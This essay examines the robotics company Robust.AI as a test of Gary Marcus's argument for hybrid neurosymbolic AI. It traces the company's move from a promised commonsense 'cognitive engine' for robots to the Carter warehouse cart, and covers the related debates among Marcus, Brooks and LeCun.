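# Robust.AI as a test of Gary Marcus's case for hybrid AI

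## The argument of "Rebooting AI" and the plan for Robust.AI

Five researchers and entrepreneurs founded Robust.AI, a robotics company in California, in 2019. They wanted to give robots common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, space, time, causes and people that humans use without instruction. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University (NYU) and prominent critic of mainstream artificial intelligence, was the first chief executive. Rodney Brooks, the chief technology officer, is a roboticist who once directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

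In the same year, Marcus and Ernest Davis, an NYU computer scientist who works on commonsense reasoning, published *Rebooting AI*, a book about why AI was unreliable and what might fix it. Robust.AI was an attempt to apply much the same diagnosis commercially. The company now sells a warehouse cart, Carter, and Marcus no longer appears in its leadership. Judging the book by this history requires comparing what the book argued with what the company promised, and the two overlap less than one might expect.

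### Deep learning, symbolic AI and hybrids

The book mainly criticizes deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers to find patterns in large amounts of data. Marcus explained the procedure in Flagship Pioneering's *Brittle, Greedy, Opaque, and Shallow*, a joint interview with Brooks. Engineers feed the network labelled examples, such as photographs with the names of what they show. For each example, backpropagation measures the gap between the network's output and the label, then adjusts the strength of the network's internal connections to shrink it. The mathematics is decades old, but it began to work well around 2012, when researchers had enough data and fast enough graphics chips to label pictures more accurately than anyone had before.

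In symbolic AI, the dominant approach from the mid-1950s until the late 1980s, programmers write down facts and rules, and the software draws conclusions from them step by step. From "all humans are mortal" and "Plato is human" it derives that Plato is mortal, and it can do the same for any other human without any training examples. The largest effort of this kind is Cyc, a store of commonsense knowledge in formal logic that the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984. It has taken thousands of person-years of work, and Marcus conceded in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) that most researchers who know of it regard it as a failure.

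A hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or reasoning. Marcus's examples include AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind that builds an explicit tree of possible moves and uses neural networks to estimate how promising each position is. Such hybrids were already familiar in 2019, but Marcus and Davis wanted the field to make them its main approach.

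### Why training on examples falls short

In InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis grant that deep learning is often very effective when training data is abundant and future cases are fundamentally similar to past ones. It works poorly when data is scarce or circumstances change, and those changes can look trivial to a person. A car that learned to drive in one city may do badly in another. In the Flagship Pioneering interview, Brooks described how a few pieces of tape on a stop sign made the vision software of self-driving cars read it as a 45-mile-an-hour sign.

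Marcus's 2020 paper uses a simple example to show why such small changes matter so much. A plain layered network is trained to copy binary numbers, so that 0010 gives 0010, and likewise for 1000, 1010 and 0100. The rule is obvious to a person. The network learns these pairs and copies some new numbers correctly, but it fails on others.

| New input | Right answer | Typical network output |
|---|---|---|
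| 1110 | 1110 | 1110 |
| 0011 | 0011 | 0010 |
| 1111 | 1111 | 1110 |

All the training numbers were even, so the right answer for the last digit was always 0. In this kind of network, each output digit depends on its own set of connections, and those for the last digit learned to produce 0. What the network had learned about the other three digits didn't carry over. Adding layers made no difference in experiments that Marcus published in 1998. A conventional program avoids this problem because the programmer defines copying as an operation on a variable, *x*, which works for every value of *x*, including values no one has tried.

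Marcus notes that success or failure on the copying test depends heavily on how one sets up the problem. A network that applied the same set of connections to every digit would copy 1111 correctly. Convolution, long a standard technique in image recognition, shares connections in much this way, and Marcus cites it approvingly as proof that built-in structure helps a network learn. The copying test is therefore good evidence that a learner needs some structure in advance, but weaker evidence that the structure has to consist of symbols.

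Larger systems of the period had similar trouble. DeepMind's Atari player reached superhuman scores at Breakout, a game in which the player uses a bat to bounce a ball into bricks, but its play collapsed when researchers at the company Vicarious moved the bat up a few pixels. Marcus takes this to mean that the system had never represented a bat or a ball, only which moves tended to score points in which arrangements of pixels.

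### Time, space and causality

In *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, an essay for the New York Times, Marcus and Davis (2019) argue that machines need more than correlations and should have basic concepts of time, space and causality from the moment they are assembled. When they typed into Google the question of whether George Washington owned a computer, none of the first ten results gave the answer, which requires placing two facts on a single timeline: when Washington lived and when computers appeared. To illustrate space and causality, they use the cheese grater, whose purpose a young child can work out from its sharp-edged holes and handle. They also point out that a photograph of two Siamese cats is unremarkable, while one of two Derek Jeters (the baseball player) must be a fake. A program can label both pictures correctly and still miss this difference, because recognizing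 it requires knowing that there are many Siamese cats but only one Derek Jeter.

Marcus gives two reasons to doubt that more data would fill these gaps. Writers leave common sense out because their readers already have it, so even an enormous collection of text contains little about what happens to the contents of a broken bottle. And a learner that begins with some framework, such as the assumption that hidden objects still exist, has far fewer hypotheses to search. Both suggest that learning from a near-blank slate will be slow and patchy. That is an empirical bet, since neither shows that data could never suffice.

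In the InfoQ interview, Marcus and Davis proposed a system with some basic knowledge built in, the ability to reason explicitly about how concepts relate, a general body of knowledge that every task can draw on, and a mechanism that keeps adding to that knowledge by observing and interacting with the world. They did not want to revive Cyc and hand-code everything. Trujillo (2023), in *A Phenomenological Reply to Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's Rebooting AI*, finds the book equally critical of classical symbolic programs, because they take a huge amount of labour, their programmers cannot foresee what the programs will encounter, and most never leave the laboratory.

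Trujillo also complains that the book's prescription reads like a "wish list". That seems fair as a comment on engineering, because Marcus and Davis specify what a machine with common sense must be able to represent and do, but say little about how to build one or in what order the pieces would become useful. They admitted it was a tall order. Unlike a book, a start-up with investors has to work out those steps.

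### What makes a machine trustworthy

Common sense is only part of what Marcus and Davis ask for in *Rebooting AI*, subtitled "Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust". For InfoQ, they also listed good engineering practice, a broad understanding of the world, an understanding of human values, and regulation. The book extract in The Economist's *Don't trust AI until we build systems that earn trust* is mostly about engineering practice. Engineers who expect a lift to carry half a ton make sure it can carry five tons. The space shuttle flew with five identical computers and could operate on one. Marcus and Davis wanted AI to have safety margins, backups, and fail-safes too, and designs that people can maintain.

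None of those habits requires a theory of common sense. A company could make a robot dependable through redundancy, careful testing and a narrow set of tasks. That robot would meet many of the requirements in the book's chapter on trust without testing the book's thesis about knowledge.

The link from understanding to safety is also weaker than the newspaper essay suggests. Marcus and Davis say there that a machine with a grasp of time, space and causality can be programmed to obey a general instruction not to harm people, and that some of the darker worries about AI would then go away. But a machine may know what harm is and still have other goals, which is presumably why values are a separate item on the InfoQ list. Marcus is more careful in his 2020 paper, where he describes reliability as one of many prerequisites of trust.

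### The four parts of "The Next Decade in AI"

That paper appeared in February 2020 and listed Marcus's affiliation as Robust AI. It is the most detailed statement of what Marcus, the company's chief executive, thought a robust machine would need. He used "robust" to mean able to apply what it knows to a wide range of problems as systematically and reliably as an ordinary adult. The paper proposes a research programme and surveys other people's systems, but it describes no software from Robust.AI.

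It starts with a hybrid architecture. Operations over variables handle abstraction, as in the copying example, but they do not explain learning, which deep learning does well. For example, OpenAI's system for solving a Rubik's cube used a conventional symbolic algorithm to work out the solution and a neural network that learned to turn the faces with a robot hand. Marcus adds a qualification that makes his position harder to test. If a neural network turned out, on close inspection, to manipulate symbols internally, he would count its success as a victory for symbols as well as for networks. Only a successful network whose workings matched nothing in the symbolic toolkit would count against him.

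Large-scale knowledge, much of it abstract and causal, comes next. A fact like "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is easy to store, but "If a bottle breaks, its contents will probably escape" is harder because it covers bottles of every size and shape and has exceptions. With Davis and Noah Frazier-Logue, Marcus had written out general axioms about containers, such as that objects are distinct and occupy regions of space, and that a closed container completely surrounds a cavity. None of the axioms mentions kettles, but the hope was that a robot could use them to work out that the water in an unfamiliar kettle with its lid on will leave only by the spout. Marcus knew of no system that could learn such axioms for itself.

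A system needs reasoning to use its knowledge, and Cyc is the best example. Given the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*, it can infer what the characters believe and expect at particular moments, with a sophistication that Marcus thought no deep learning system had approached. But engineers had first translated the story into logic by hand. Marcus suspected that the main bottleneck was less in reasoning than in getting the right information into a usable form.

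The last part is the cognitive model, a system's internal account of what exists in a situation and how its parts relate, which the system can update and reason over. A person who hears that a shelf holds two books and that someone has added another will think of a shelf with three. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, could not do this reliably. In two examples, it gave the right type of answer, a number and a place, but both answers were wrong. When Marcus prompted it with six frogs on a log, of which two leave and three join, it put the total at seventeen. Asked about clothes that someone had dropped off at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected, it placed them "at my mom's house".

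Marcus conjectured that nobody could build rich cognitive models automatically without the other three parts, or achieve robust intelligence without such models. He expected the whole programme to take much of the coming decade, and he claimed only that hybrids were necessary for robust AI, not that they were sufficient. He also wrote that the programme did not require anyone to abandon deep learning.

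### What the company said it would build

Robust.AI had announced itself eight months earlier, in June 2019, with a much shorter timetable. *Robust AI building common sense toolbox for robots* (Crowe, 2019) lists three founders besides Marcus and Brooks: Mohamed Amer, chief science officer, from the research institute SRI International; Anthony Jules, chief operating officer, who had held the same post at Redwood Robotics; and Henrik Christensen, a professor of robotics at the University of California San Diego. Brooks was not an obvious ally for Marcus, because he had made his name opposing symbolic world models.

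Marcus told Crowe that Robust.AI was building a general-purpose "cognitive engine" for robots operating in any changing, flexible environment. Christensen said that plenty of people were already working on navigation and gripping, and that the company would add a layer of reasoning on top. He said a team of 15 to 20 would have a prototype within 12 months, and the company would license the software to other firms. Construction, last-mile delivery and manufacturing seemed to him sensible markets, with homes much later because margins there are small. A job advertisement reproduced in The Next Web's *5 of the smartest people in AI teamed up* (2019) also mentions warehouses.

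The engine was to be a hybrid. Marcus said the company would combine deep learning, which he called "just one tool among many", with older symbolic techniques. Peter Barrett of Playground Global, the firm that led the first funding round, made the investors' case in Axios' *Teaching bots how the world works*. He argued that "brute-forcing deep learning" would not give robots a deeper understanding of the world, and that ideas from symbolic AI were necessary to close the gap between their mechanical and intellectual abilities. MIT Technology Review's *AI mavericks want to build a better brain for industrial robots* noted at the time that Marcus had not said exactly what the platform would entail.

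In October 2020 the company raised another $15 million, bringing its total to $22.5 million. According to The Robot Report's *Robust.AI closes Series A funding to continue developing cognitive engine for robots* (2020), it planned to spend the money on developing the platform and initial partnerships. Marcus still spoke of "injecting cognition and common sense" into the software that runs robots, and Brooks predicted that most robotics companies would find the result irresistible. By then, the 12 months for the prototype had passed. The announcement named no customer and described no working version of the engine.

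### A couch or a bed

Christensen gave the most concrete example of what the engine might do. Suppose a robot's deep learning software cannot decide whether an object is a couch or a bed. He told Crowe that the object is probably a couch if the robot is in a living room and probably a bed if it is in a bedroom.

Christensen gave no figures, but some invented ones show how the correction works. Say the image alone slightly favours "bed", by 0.55 to 0.45, and that couches outnumber beds in living rooms by 9 to 1. Multiply the two sets of odds:

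couch : bed = (0.45 × 9) : (0.55 × 1) = 4.05 : 0.55

The probability of "couch" is then 4.05 / (4.05 + 0.55), or about 0.88, so the result changes from weakly favouring the wrong answer to fairly confidently favouring the right one. This calculation assumes that the image score reflects only the object. If the television in the background has already influenced that score, multiplying by 9 counts the evidence from the room twice.

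This is a sensible way to make a robot less brittle, but it does not by itself require symbols. A programmer could write the rule about living rooms by hand, or a program could get the 9 to 1 figure by counting furniture in a large set of homes. Christensen said in the same interview that the company had talked to iRobot about using its data on the layout of homes. A network trained on whole rooms might also learn the pattern without anyone stating it.

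Exceptions would make a stronger case for explicit knowledge. If someone said that a resident who can no longer climb the stairs now sleeps in the living room, a person would immediately change their expectations for that house only. A robot with a cognitive model could record the new fact and let it override the general count. But a learned system that accepted instructions might handle the exception as well.

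### Three separate claims

Behind the plan for Robust.AI stood three claims, and someone could accept any one of them and doubt the others:

1. Deep learning alone is unreliable in open-ended settings.
2. Explicit knowledge and reasoning would repair that unreliability.
3. Robot makers would buy an engine that supplied them.

Most of the evidence in the book and the 2020 paper concerns unreliability. The taped stop sign, the shifted bat and the seventeen frogs are all failures of particular systems from 2020 or before, and they are strong evidence that those systems were unreliable. A reader could accept all of these examples and still expect more varied training data, better sensors or a human supervisor to fix the problem.

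Marcus had less evidence for his proposed solution. He could point to hybrids that did well at Go, web search and questions about pictures, and to Cyc's inferences from a hand-translated play. These examples gave reason to pursue the approach, but none involved a robot working in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Robot makers' interest in the engine depends on what it would cost to fit it to each maker's machines, whether they would let an outside supplier provide such a central part of their product, and whether their own customers wanted robots for open-ended places. Neither the book nor the paper discusses these questions. In June 2019, Christensen was still asking companies which market to start with.

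## What Robust.AI built from 2020 to 2026

Brooks writes in *AMRs Way Back in 2020* that Robust.AI's software was running on robots from three other companies by the end of 2020, though he doesn't name them. These were autonomous mobile robots (AMRs), wheeled machines that plan their own route through a building instead of following a fixed track. Robust.AI planned to use one general-purpose set of programs for robots in homes, hospitals, shops, factories, warehouses and buildings under construction. Winn (2026) reports in *Helping robots fit into the human workplace* that Brooks compared the idea in 2019 to a video game engine for training robots.

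The robots of 2020 gave the cognitive engine very little to reason about. They detected obstacles with lidar, a spinning laser that measures distance from reflected light. To keep costs down, it scanned a single horizontal plane 20 to 30 centimetres above the floor. In such a scan, Christensen's couch and bed would each have been a few straight lines. The robots' computers were too weak to run neural networks, so the robots could detect an obstacle but not identify it. Brooks writes that the three companies' robots had these limits even with Robust.AI's software on top.

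### Disinfecting robots

In May 2020 the company was working on both the engine and a robot of its own. IPQwery's list of the company's patents and trademarks, *Robust AI, Inc*, includes a trademark application of 6 May for software described as a "cognitive engine". Two days later the company filed provisional patent applications for a cleaning robot and for "robotic social interaction", which Robust AI's *Cleaning robot* (2021) cites as its starting point. Winn attributes the move into disinfection to the Covid-19 pandemic.

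The cleaning robot would build a three-dimensional model of a room, pick out a surface, drive up to it and shine ultraviolet light on it from close range. Existing ultraviolet systems used lamps so powerful that a person standing a metre away would exceed the safe dose within seconds, so everyone had to leave the room. Robust.AI wanted its robot to work while people were still there. To help make this possible, the robot described in the companion patent predicts where a person is heading, checks whether that path crosses its own, and replans if it does.

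Marcus is among the inventors on both patents, along with Brooks, Jules and Amer, so he took part in the company's first move into hardware. The company was still promoting the engine when it raised money that October.

### Grace, Carter and a new chief executive

By late 2021, Robust.AI's hardware was a cart. The company filed its first patent application for one on 30 November, naming as inventors Brooks, Jules and Leila Takayama, a specialist in how people and robots interact. On 21 June 2022 it presented the cart, called Carter, and fleet software called Grace.

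*Robust.AI Unveils Software Suite Grace™ & Hardware Product Carter™* (2022) describes Carter as a "concept". The company was still talking to possible manufacturing partners and early customers. Robust.AI had set out to improve other makers' robots, but decided to design its own because, it said, it had found while developing Grace that existing autonomous mobile robots were slow to build, deploy and adopt for many uses.

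Grace was also a much narrower product than the engine. It divided work between people and robots, mapped a building with cameras, recognized people and objects, and let warehouse managers change a fleet's behaviour without writing code. Robust.AI offered it for warehouses, more than 80% of which had no automation, according to the press release. Amazon had just announced Proteus, a warehouse robot that stops when it might bump into someone. WIRED reported in *This warehouse robot reads human body language* (2022) that Robust.AI hoped to go further, with robots that could see what workers were doing and help them.

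The same press release announced that Jules was becoming chief executive. It does not mention Marcus, whom Crowe had listed as chief executive in June 2019. Aspen Digital's undated biography, *Gary Marcus*, calls him founder and executive chairman, so he may have held that title after stepping down as chief executive. The "Founding & Leadership Team" in the company's May 2025 slides, *Collaborative productivity is within reach*, omits him, but it also omits Amer, the founding chief science officer. Marcus's 2026 profile at the World Economic Forum lists other posts but none at Robust.AI. The date and reason for his departure are not public.

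### How Carter finds its way

Carter looks like a utility cart, with shelves, a touch screen and a handlebar. It navigates by visual SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), building a map from camera images while working out its position on it.

This is difficult because each needs the other. A robot can estimate how far it has travelled from the turning of its wheels, but small errors add up. If the estimate drifts by 1%, the robot's position on its map will be 4 metres out after a 400-metre circuit of a warehouse. If it then recognizes a rack it passed at the start, the two positions must coincide, so it can spread the 4-metre correction back along the route. Brooks worked on this step, known as loop closing, in 1985, and two researchers in Toulouse invented it independently. Brooks says the technique took more than 30 years to become practical with cameras.

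Graphics chips small enough to carry on board made Carter's camera-based navigation practical. In slides for a September 2025 talk, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, Brooks (2025) reports that Carter has pairs of cameras facing in four directions, which cover everything from the floor to a height of seven feet. Neural networks help calculate depth from the small differences between paired images. Carter locates itself to within 5 centimetres, ten times a second, and the company mapped a site of 258,000 square feet (about 24,000 square metres) in three hours. When the chips aren't needed for localization, they run networks that label objects and recognize what people are doing.

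Some of the training for those labels may use artificial images instead of photographs. A November 2022 patent application describes a program that simulates a robot driving through a model of the building, places many varied copies of an object along the way, and trains a recognizer on the resulting images. This would let a customer add a new kind of bin or trolley without collecting thousands of pictures of it.

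Cameras have a safety advantage over a single laser plane, which can miss a shelf sticking out at chest height. Price is another advantage, according to *RobustAI and Carter™ featured in TechCrunch*, a November 2024 article. But Brooks points out that safety regulations for AMRs are still written on the assumption that the robots use lidar. The company does not intend to rely on cameras alone forever, and in June 2026 it chose radar from the car-parts supplier Aptiv for the third generation of Carter.

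### Picking an order

In a typical warehouse, workers walk the aisles with a cart, collecting items for several orders at once. The 2025 slides and an interview with Brooks by Malik (2025), in *iRobot Founder*, describe how Carter changes this work. The fleet software assigns a batch of orders to a cart, which drives itself to the first item. The worker still does all the grasping, while the cart's screen shows what to take, a scanner checks the barcode, and a light marks the container in which the item belongs. At the end, the worker marks the round as finished and the cart takes the goods away. Without Carter, the worker might have to push a heavy load 400 feet and walk back.

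At any point the worker can take hold of the handlebar and steer. A sensor measures how hard and in which direction the person is pushing, and the motors amplify the push. The company's patents also describe a second force that the software can add as a navigational cue:

force on the cart = (multiplier × worker's push) + navigational cue

All three forces have a direction as well as a size. In an invented example, a push of 10 newtons and a multiplier of 5 would drive the cart forward with 50 newtons. If the software added a cue of 20 newtons in the opposite direction, 30 newtons would remain, and the worker would feel the cart resisting without having to read a warning or give a command.

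The handlebar also makes the software's mistakes less serious. Brooks told Malik that whoever grabs the cart is in charge of it, much as an owner could pick up a stuck Roomba. A robot that anyone can push out of the way needs less common sense than one that must get itself out of every difficulty.

### The blocked aisle

Brooks's best illustration of what Carter knows, also from the Malik interview, is an aisle with something in it.

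| Carter recognizes | Relevant fact | Carter's response |
|---|---|---|
| A person | People usually move | Waits, then tries to go round |
| A pallet | A pallet will not move by itself | Turns round and reports the aisle as blocked |
| A ladder | Someone may be up it | Keeps away |

Neural networks first recognize the obstacle, which the AMRs of 2020 could not do. The label then determines what the cart should expect. If a detour takes a minute, a person normally steps aside within ten seconds, and a pallet may stay put for an hour, the cart should wait for the person but go around the pallet. Finally, the cart reports the pallet to the central system, which can send other carts by another route before they reach it.

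This is a modest kind of common sense. "A pallet will not move by itself" is the sort of everyday causal fact that Marcus wanted machines to have, and acting on it makes Carter more useful than a robot that just stops. But a programmer could get the behaviour in the table with three hand-written rules. Those rules would fail on a pallet that is about to move because it is on a forklift's forks, and on a worker who has collapsed and is not about to move. Someone who understood why pallets stay where they are would get both cases right. Brooks calls Carter's behaviour "simple intelligence", which is what he thinks engineers can make reliable today.

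The warehouse setting helps the simple rules work. TechCrunch's *MIT robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks thinks people are vastly overestimating generative AI*, published in June 2024, quotes him describing warehouses as "pretty constrained". The lighting is steady, workers keep the floor clear because they push carts too, and few of them have reason to obstruct a robot. Winn calls warehouses fast-changing. Both descriptions can be true, since people and goods move about all day but most fall into a fairly small number of familiar types.

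### Customers and results

Robust.AI announced its first partnership with DHL Supply Chain, the contract-logistics arm of the delivery company, on 1 February 2024. DHL was its biggest customer by September 2025. *Robust.AI Press Releases* gives the later steps:

| Date | Announcement |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Launch of the Carter Pro robot |
| April 2025 | Productivity gains of more than 60% at DHL |
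| May 2025 | Manufacturing partnership with Foxconn |
| November 2025 | Deployment at Saddle Creek, a logistics company |
| December 2025 | Five-year alliance with DHL in Mexico |
| July 2026 | Deployment at ShipLab in California; 24 robots for two O'Neill Logistics centres |

On 17 August 2026 the company said it had deployed more than 100 Carters and was doubling deployments every six months. If that rate had held for the previous year, only about 25 robots would have been in use in August 2025, and O'Neill alone ordered nearly that many. The same announcement, *Robust.AI Appoints Marin Tchakarov CEO as Orders for Carter Mobile Robot Soar* (2026), said that Tchakarov, previously head of the warehouse-robot maker Fox Robotics, would replace Jules, who became chief innovation officer.

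A hundred robots is a small fleet, but Brooks uses "deployed" strictly. In Heater's *Rodney Brooks on the Realities of Deploying Robots*, he distinguishes robots that a customer's operation depends on every day from those that run in a demonstration off to one side. His test is whether customers call at three in the morning when something goes wrong, and Robust.AI had received one such call.

A 60% productivity gain means a worker handles 1.6 times as many items in the same period, so an item that used to take 60 seconds takes 37.5. Machine Minds' *Robots Built for People*, the notes to a podcast with Jules, says that DHL achieved this without changing the warehouse's layout. In its May 2025 slides, Robust.AI claims first-day gains of 50% at highly optimized sites and of two to three times at less optimized ones. Neither source includes what the company counted, for how long, or what equipment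 the workers had used before. All these figures come from Robust.AI and its chief executive, who were selling the product.

Even if the figures are right, they measure the effect of the whole cart. Brooks told Malik that pickers typically walk 30,000 steps a day and that the main thing Carter does is reduce this walking. The screen and lights also save time. A cart with the same lights that followed a fixed route might achieve part of the gain, so the 60% figure doesn't show how much Carter's recognition of people and pallets contributes. Measuring that would require running the same warehouse with those functions on and off.

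### Language models and coding agents

Large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language, became widely popular only after Carter's launch. Someone suggested to Brooks that Robust.AI add one to its system so people could tell the robots where to go. He told TechCrunch that this would slow things down. Orders already arrive as data from the warehouse's management software, and if 10,000 have to leave within two hours, the system must handle more than 80 a minute. Planning and optimization software is suited to this task and doesn't need the orders put into sentences.

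Brooks's argument was about how instructions reach a fleet, and it did not depend on whether an LLM can reason or work out what to do about a pallet on a forklift truck. He thought spoken instructions might be useful for robots caring for old people at home, and by September 2025 his slides listed LLM-based speech interaction among the capabilities "coming along" for indoor robots.

The company's own work has changed more quickly. In August 2026 Brooks told Heater that "the whole company is pivoting" because coding agents, LLM-based programs that write and revise software, had "gotten real" over the previous few months. Part of Jules's new job was to pursue this. Brooks did not say that a language model now directs Carter, and his 2024 objection would still apply if one did. A coding agent, by contrast, can spend an hour writing a better route planner, which can then process orders in milliseconds.

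Robust.AI also said that it would launch a platform later in 2026 that would use data collected by its carts to answer customers' questions about how to arrange their stock or where to use their staff better. Jules called these records of robots and workers interacting the most valuable dataset in warehouse robotics. The company had expected in 2019 to sell robot makers a layer of reasoning, but seven years later its chief innovation officer was placing much of his hope in data.

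### Carter and the 2020 programme

In his 2020 paper, Marcus called for a hybrid architecture, large-scale abstract knowledge, reasoning and cognitive models. Carter clearly has a hybrid architecture, at least by the standard Marcus applied to OpenAI's Rubik's cube system. Neural networks handle perception, and conventional programs handle much of the rest. The 13 AI tools on Brooks's 2025 list for the company include neural ones, such as image labelling and body tracking, and conventional ones, such as geometric path planning, optimization and Kalman filters, which combine a series of noisy measurements into a running estimate of, say, a robot's position. Most of the conventional tools calculate with numbers, though, and do not draw conclusions from stated facts. If they are enough to make Carter a hybrid, then ordinary navigation programs make many other robots hybrids too.

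Explicit knowledge survived the change of product. A diagram in Brooks's slides has a component labelled "ontological mess of knowledge", an ontology being an organized account of what kinds of things exist. The component contains trained neural categories, geometry, simple physics, maps, types of situation, and objects with rules for handling them. This knowledge is local and practical, far from the general axioms about containers that Marcus hoped would apply to any bottle or kettle. For example, the rule "keep away from ladders" protects a worker on a ladder, but a robot that knew why the rule existed would also keep away from a worker standing on a stack of crates.

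Carter's reasoning is similarly specialized. The software breaks a day's work into missions, plans routes, and makes a new plan when one fails. This involves inferences about space and tasks, but not the kind Cyc makes about what Juliet believes. There is no public evidence that Carter has a general common-sense knowledge base or a general reasoner. Neither appears among Brooks's 13 tools, and none of the 21 patent entries that IPQwery listed up to October 2025 describes either. The company could be keeping such a system secret, but that would be odd after announcing it so prominently in 2019.

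The cognitive model has the closest counterpart in Robust.AI's work. A patent application of August 2024 describes a "global scene graph", a shared representation of the building that the fleet software assembles from the carts' cameras and uses to plan routes and tasks. When a cart reports a pallet, the system can update which aisles it lists as open, much as Marcus wanted a machine to keep track of the frogs on a log. A model like this could record that a pallet is blocking aisle 12, but it would need knowledge of people that Robust.AI has not publicly claimed for Carter to work out that the driver who left it there has gone to lunch and will probably move it at one o'clock.

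## How the founders, supporters and critics read the company

Very few people have published a judgement of Robust.AI itself, and most of them wrote in the week of its launch, when there was little to judge but the team. The Next Web (2019) doubted that anyone could find a better-suited group to start a robotics company, but warned that talent and clout would not be enough. Peter Barrett praised the approach, but he was an investor. Axios described a "wild debate" over whether machines should learn nearly everything from scratch or begin with some basic concepts about the world, and placed the new company "firmly in the second camp". Later arguments have mostly been about Marcus and his ideas, and his critics seldom mention the company.

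### Two different starting points

Marcus and Brooks started from very different views of AI, but Marcus told Crowe in 2019 that they had bonded over their scepticism about it and were "converging from two different points".

Brooks made his name by rejecting detailed internal models. According to MIT Technology Review's *Rodney Brooks* (2019), a typical mobile robot of the late 1970s rolled a little way, stopped, took pictures and plotted its next move, covering a metre every 15 minutes. In December 1984, while watching insects at his in-laws' home in Thailand, Brooks decided that brains with as few as 100,000 neurons could not be doing the mathematics he was asking of his robots. Back at MIT he built Allen, a robot with sonar and three layers of simple rules. The first layer made it avoid obstacles, the second made it wander, and the third made it head for distant places. The third suppressed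 the second, and the first took over whenever something got in the way. Allen could move around a crowded room without making a plan.

Brooks defended this approach in a 1990 paper, "Elephants Don't Play Chess". He wrote that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail, and that a robot only has to sense it well enough and often enough. On this principle, a robot should find out whether an aisle is clear by going to look.

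Marcus wanted richer models of things that cannot be seen, such as the water inside a closed kettle or what Juliet believes about Romeo. His position and Brooks's conflict less than their slogans suggest. Brooks built reflexes into robots and Marcus wanted to build in concepts, so neither expected a robot to learn everything from data, and to that extent Axios classified both correctly. But they disagreed about how much a robot has to represent before it can act sensibly, which is the question that building a "cognitive engine" was supposed to settle.

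Carter doesn't fully match either man's earlier position. It plans routes on a map, and its fleet software keeps a shared record of the building. It now depends on the kind of mathematics in what Brooks calls "the most boring paper in the world", which he was working on just before the trip to Thailand. The paper is about how a robot could allow for its own imprecise movements when updating a map.

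This makes Robust.AI an awkward test of Marcus's view. If the engine had worked, it would have been unusually good evidence for his view, because Rodney Brooks, a roboticist famous for distrusting world models, would have been selling one. The engine's absence is harder to interpret. Richer models may have proved too difficult, or the engineers may have turned to the simpler methods that Brooks, their chief technology officer, had trusted since the 1980s. There is no public sign that Brooks resisted the original plan. He promoted the engine in 2020, and in the 2021 *Rodney Brooks* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman still introduced the company's mission as teaching robots common sense.

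### How Brooks explains progress

Brooks says little about symbols or neural networks when he explains what makes a robot succeed. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics*, he argues that a robot should not look more capable than it is, and that robots must not take away people's agency, especially when the robots fail. He also thinks a technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time, and ten more years for each additional nine.

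A hypothetical fleet that makes 10,000 stops a day shows why Brooks cares about each additional nine of reliability. If it succeeds at 99.9% of its stops, it still fails ten times a day. At 99.99% it fails once a day, but by Brooks's rule that improvement takes another decade.

In 2019 Robust.AI had not yet built even a prototype of its engine. If one had appeared on schedule in 2020, Brooks's rule would have put a dependable product in 2030 or later, a long time for a company funded by venture capital. Neural image recognition, by contrast, had begun to work well around 2012, ten years before Carter's launch. On this account, the company chose the mature technology, and its choice doesn't show whether Marcus's programme would eventually work. The rule is only a generalization from Brooks's nearly five decades in robotics, though, and he supports it with experience and examples rather than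 a count of technologies.

His examples of lost agency include hospital robots that wait in front of lift doors and block the staff they are meant to help. Driverless cars have also stopped on top of fire hoses, and firefighters had no way to move the cars. Carter's handlebar is an obvious answer to this problem. Jules similarly tells Winn that success depends on how the robot, the workers and the software behind them perform together.

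Brooks told Heater that a hundred deployed robots need a team ready around the clock, and the company was hiring people closer to its customers' sites. He also explained the change of chief executive in August 2026. He said that he and Jules spend their free time on technical work, and the board wanted someone who would spend it on customers. These views come from people who sell carts, but they are plausible reasons for a cart to succeed, and none depends on hybrid AI being right.

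### What Marcus cites instead

Marcus has not offered Robust.AI as evidence in his main replies to critics since it changed products, though he has had good opportunities. In *How New are Yann LeCun’s “New” Ideas?*, published about three months after Carter's launch, Marcus (2022) cited his papers and books to defend his record. In *Open letter responding to Yann LeCun*, he named two hybrids from other companies: AlphaGeometry, DeepMind's program for geometry problems, and Cicero, Meta's program for playing the board game Diplomacy.

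Marcus's author biographies differ in which companies they cite as credentials. Project Syndicate's undated note lists him as founder of both Robust.AI and Geometric.AI, his earlier machine learning company. The note in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) mentions only Geometric.AI.

An interview from before Carter's launch suggests why Marcus might leave it out. In Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*, published on 3 November 2021, he said there had been no progress in 60 years towards a robot like Rosie from *The Jetsons*, which someone could ask to mind the children and make dinner. He said people had managed only "bits and pieces", such as robots that carry things from one place to another. Robust.AI filed its first patent application for a cart later that month.

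By that standard, even a hugely successful Carter would not count as progress on the problem Marcus cares about. His position is consistent, and it would be unfair to read his silence as an admission that the idea failed. But it also means he has no public result to cite from seven years of Robust.AI.

### "He has never contributed anything to AI"

The best-known attack on Marcus came from Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and then Meta's chief AI scientist. In a September 2022 ZDNET interview, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he said Marcus was a psychologist who "has never contributed anything to AI" and had never written a peer-reviewed paper on the subject.

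The claim about papers was wrong. ZDNET added a correction listing five papers, two of them about reasoning over containers. Marcus replied the next day that his most important AI paper was his 1998 work on the limits of neural networks. He also cited his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, which he said two leaders in neurosymbolic AI regard as vital to their approach.

LeCun made a better point just before the insult. He said that some people want to add symbolic reasoning on top of neural networks, and "I don't know how to do this." Marcus's publications don't fully answer that, because they identify a weakness in neural networks but formalize only a small part of what a remedy would need. In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, Marcus concedes that a solution he and Davis proposed for one such part was "hardly elegant" and covered "just one small facet of a very large challenge".

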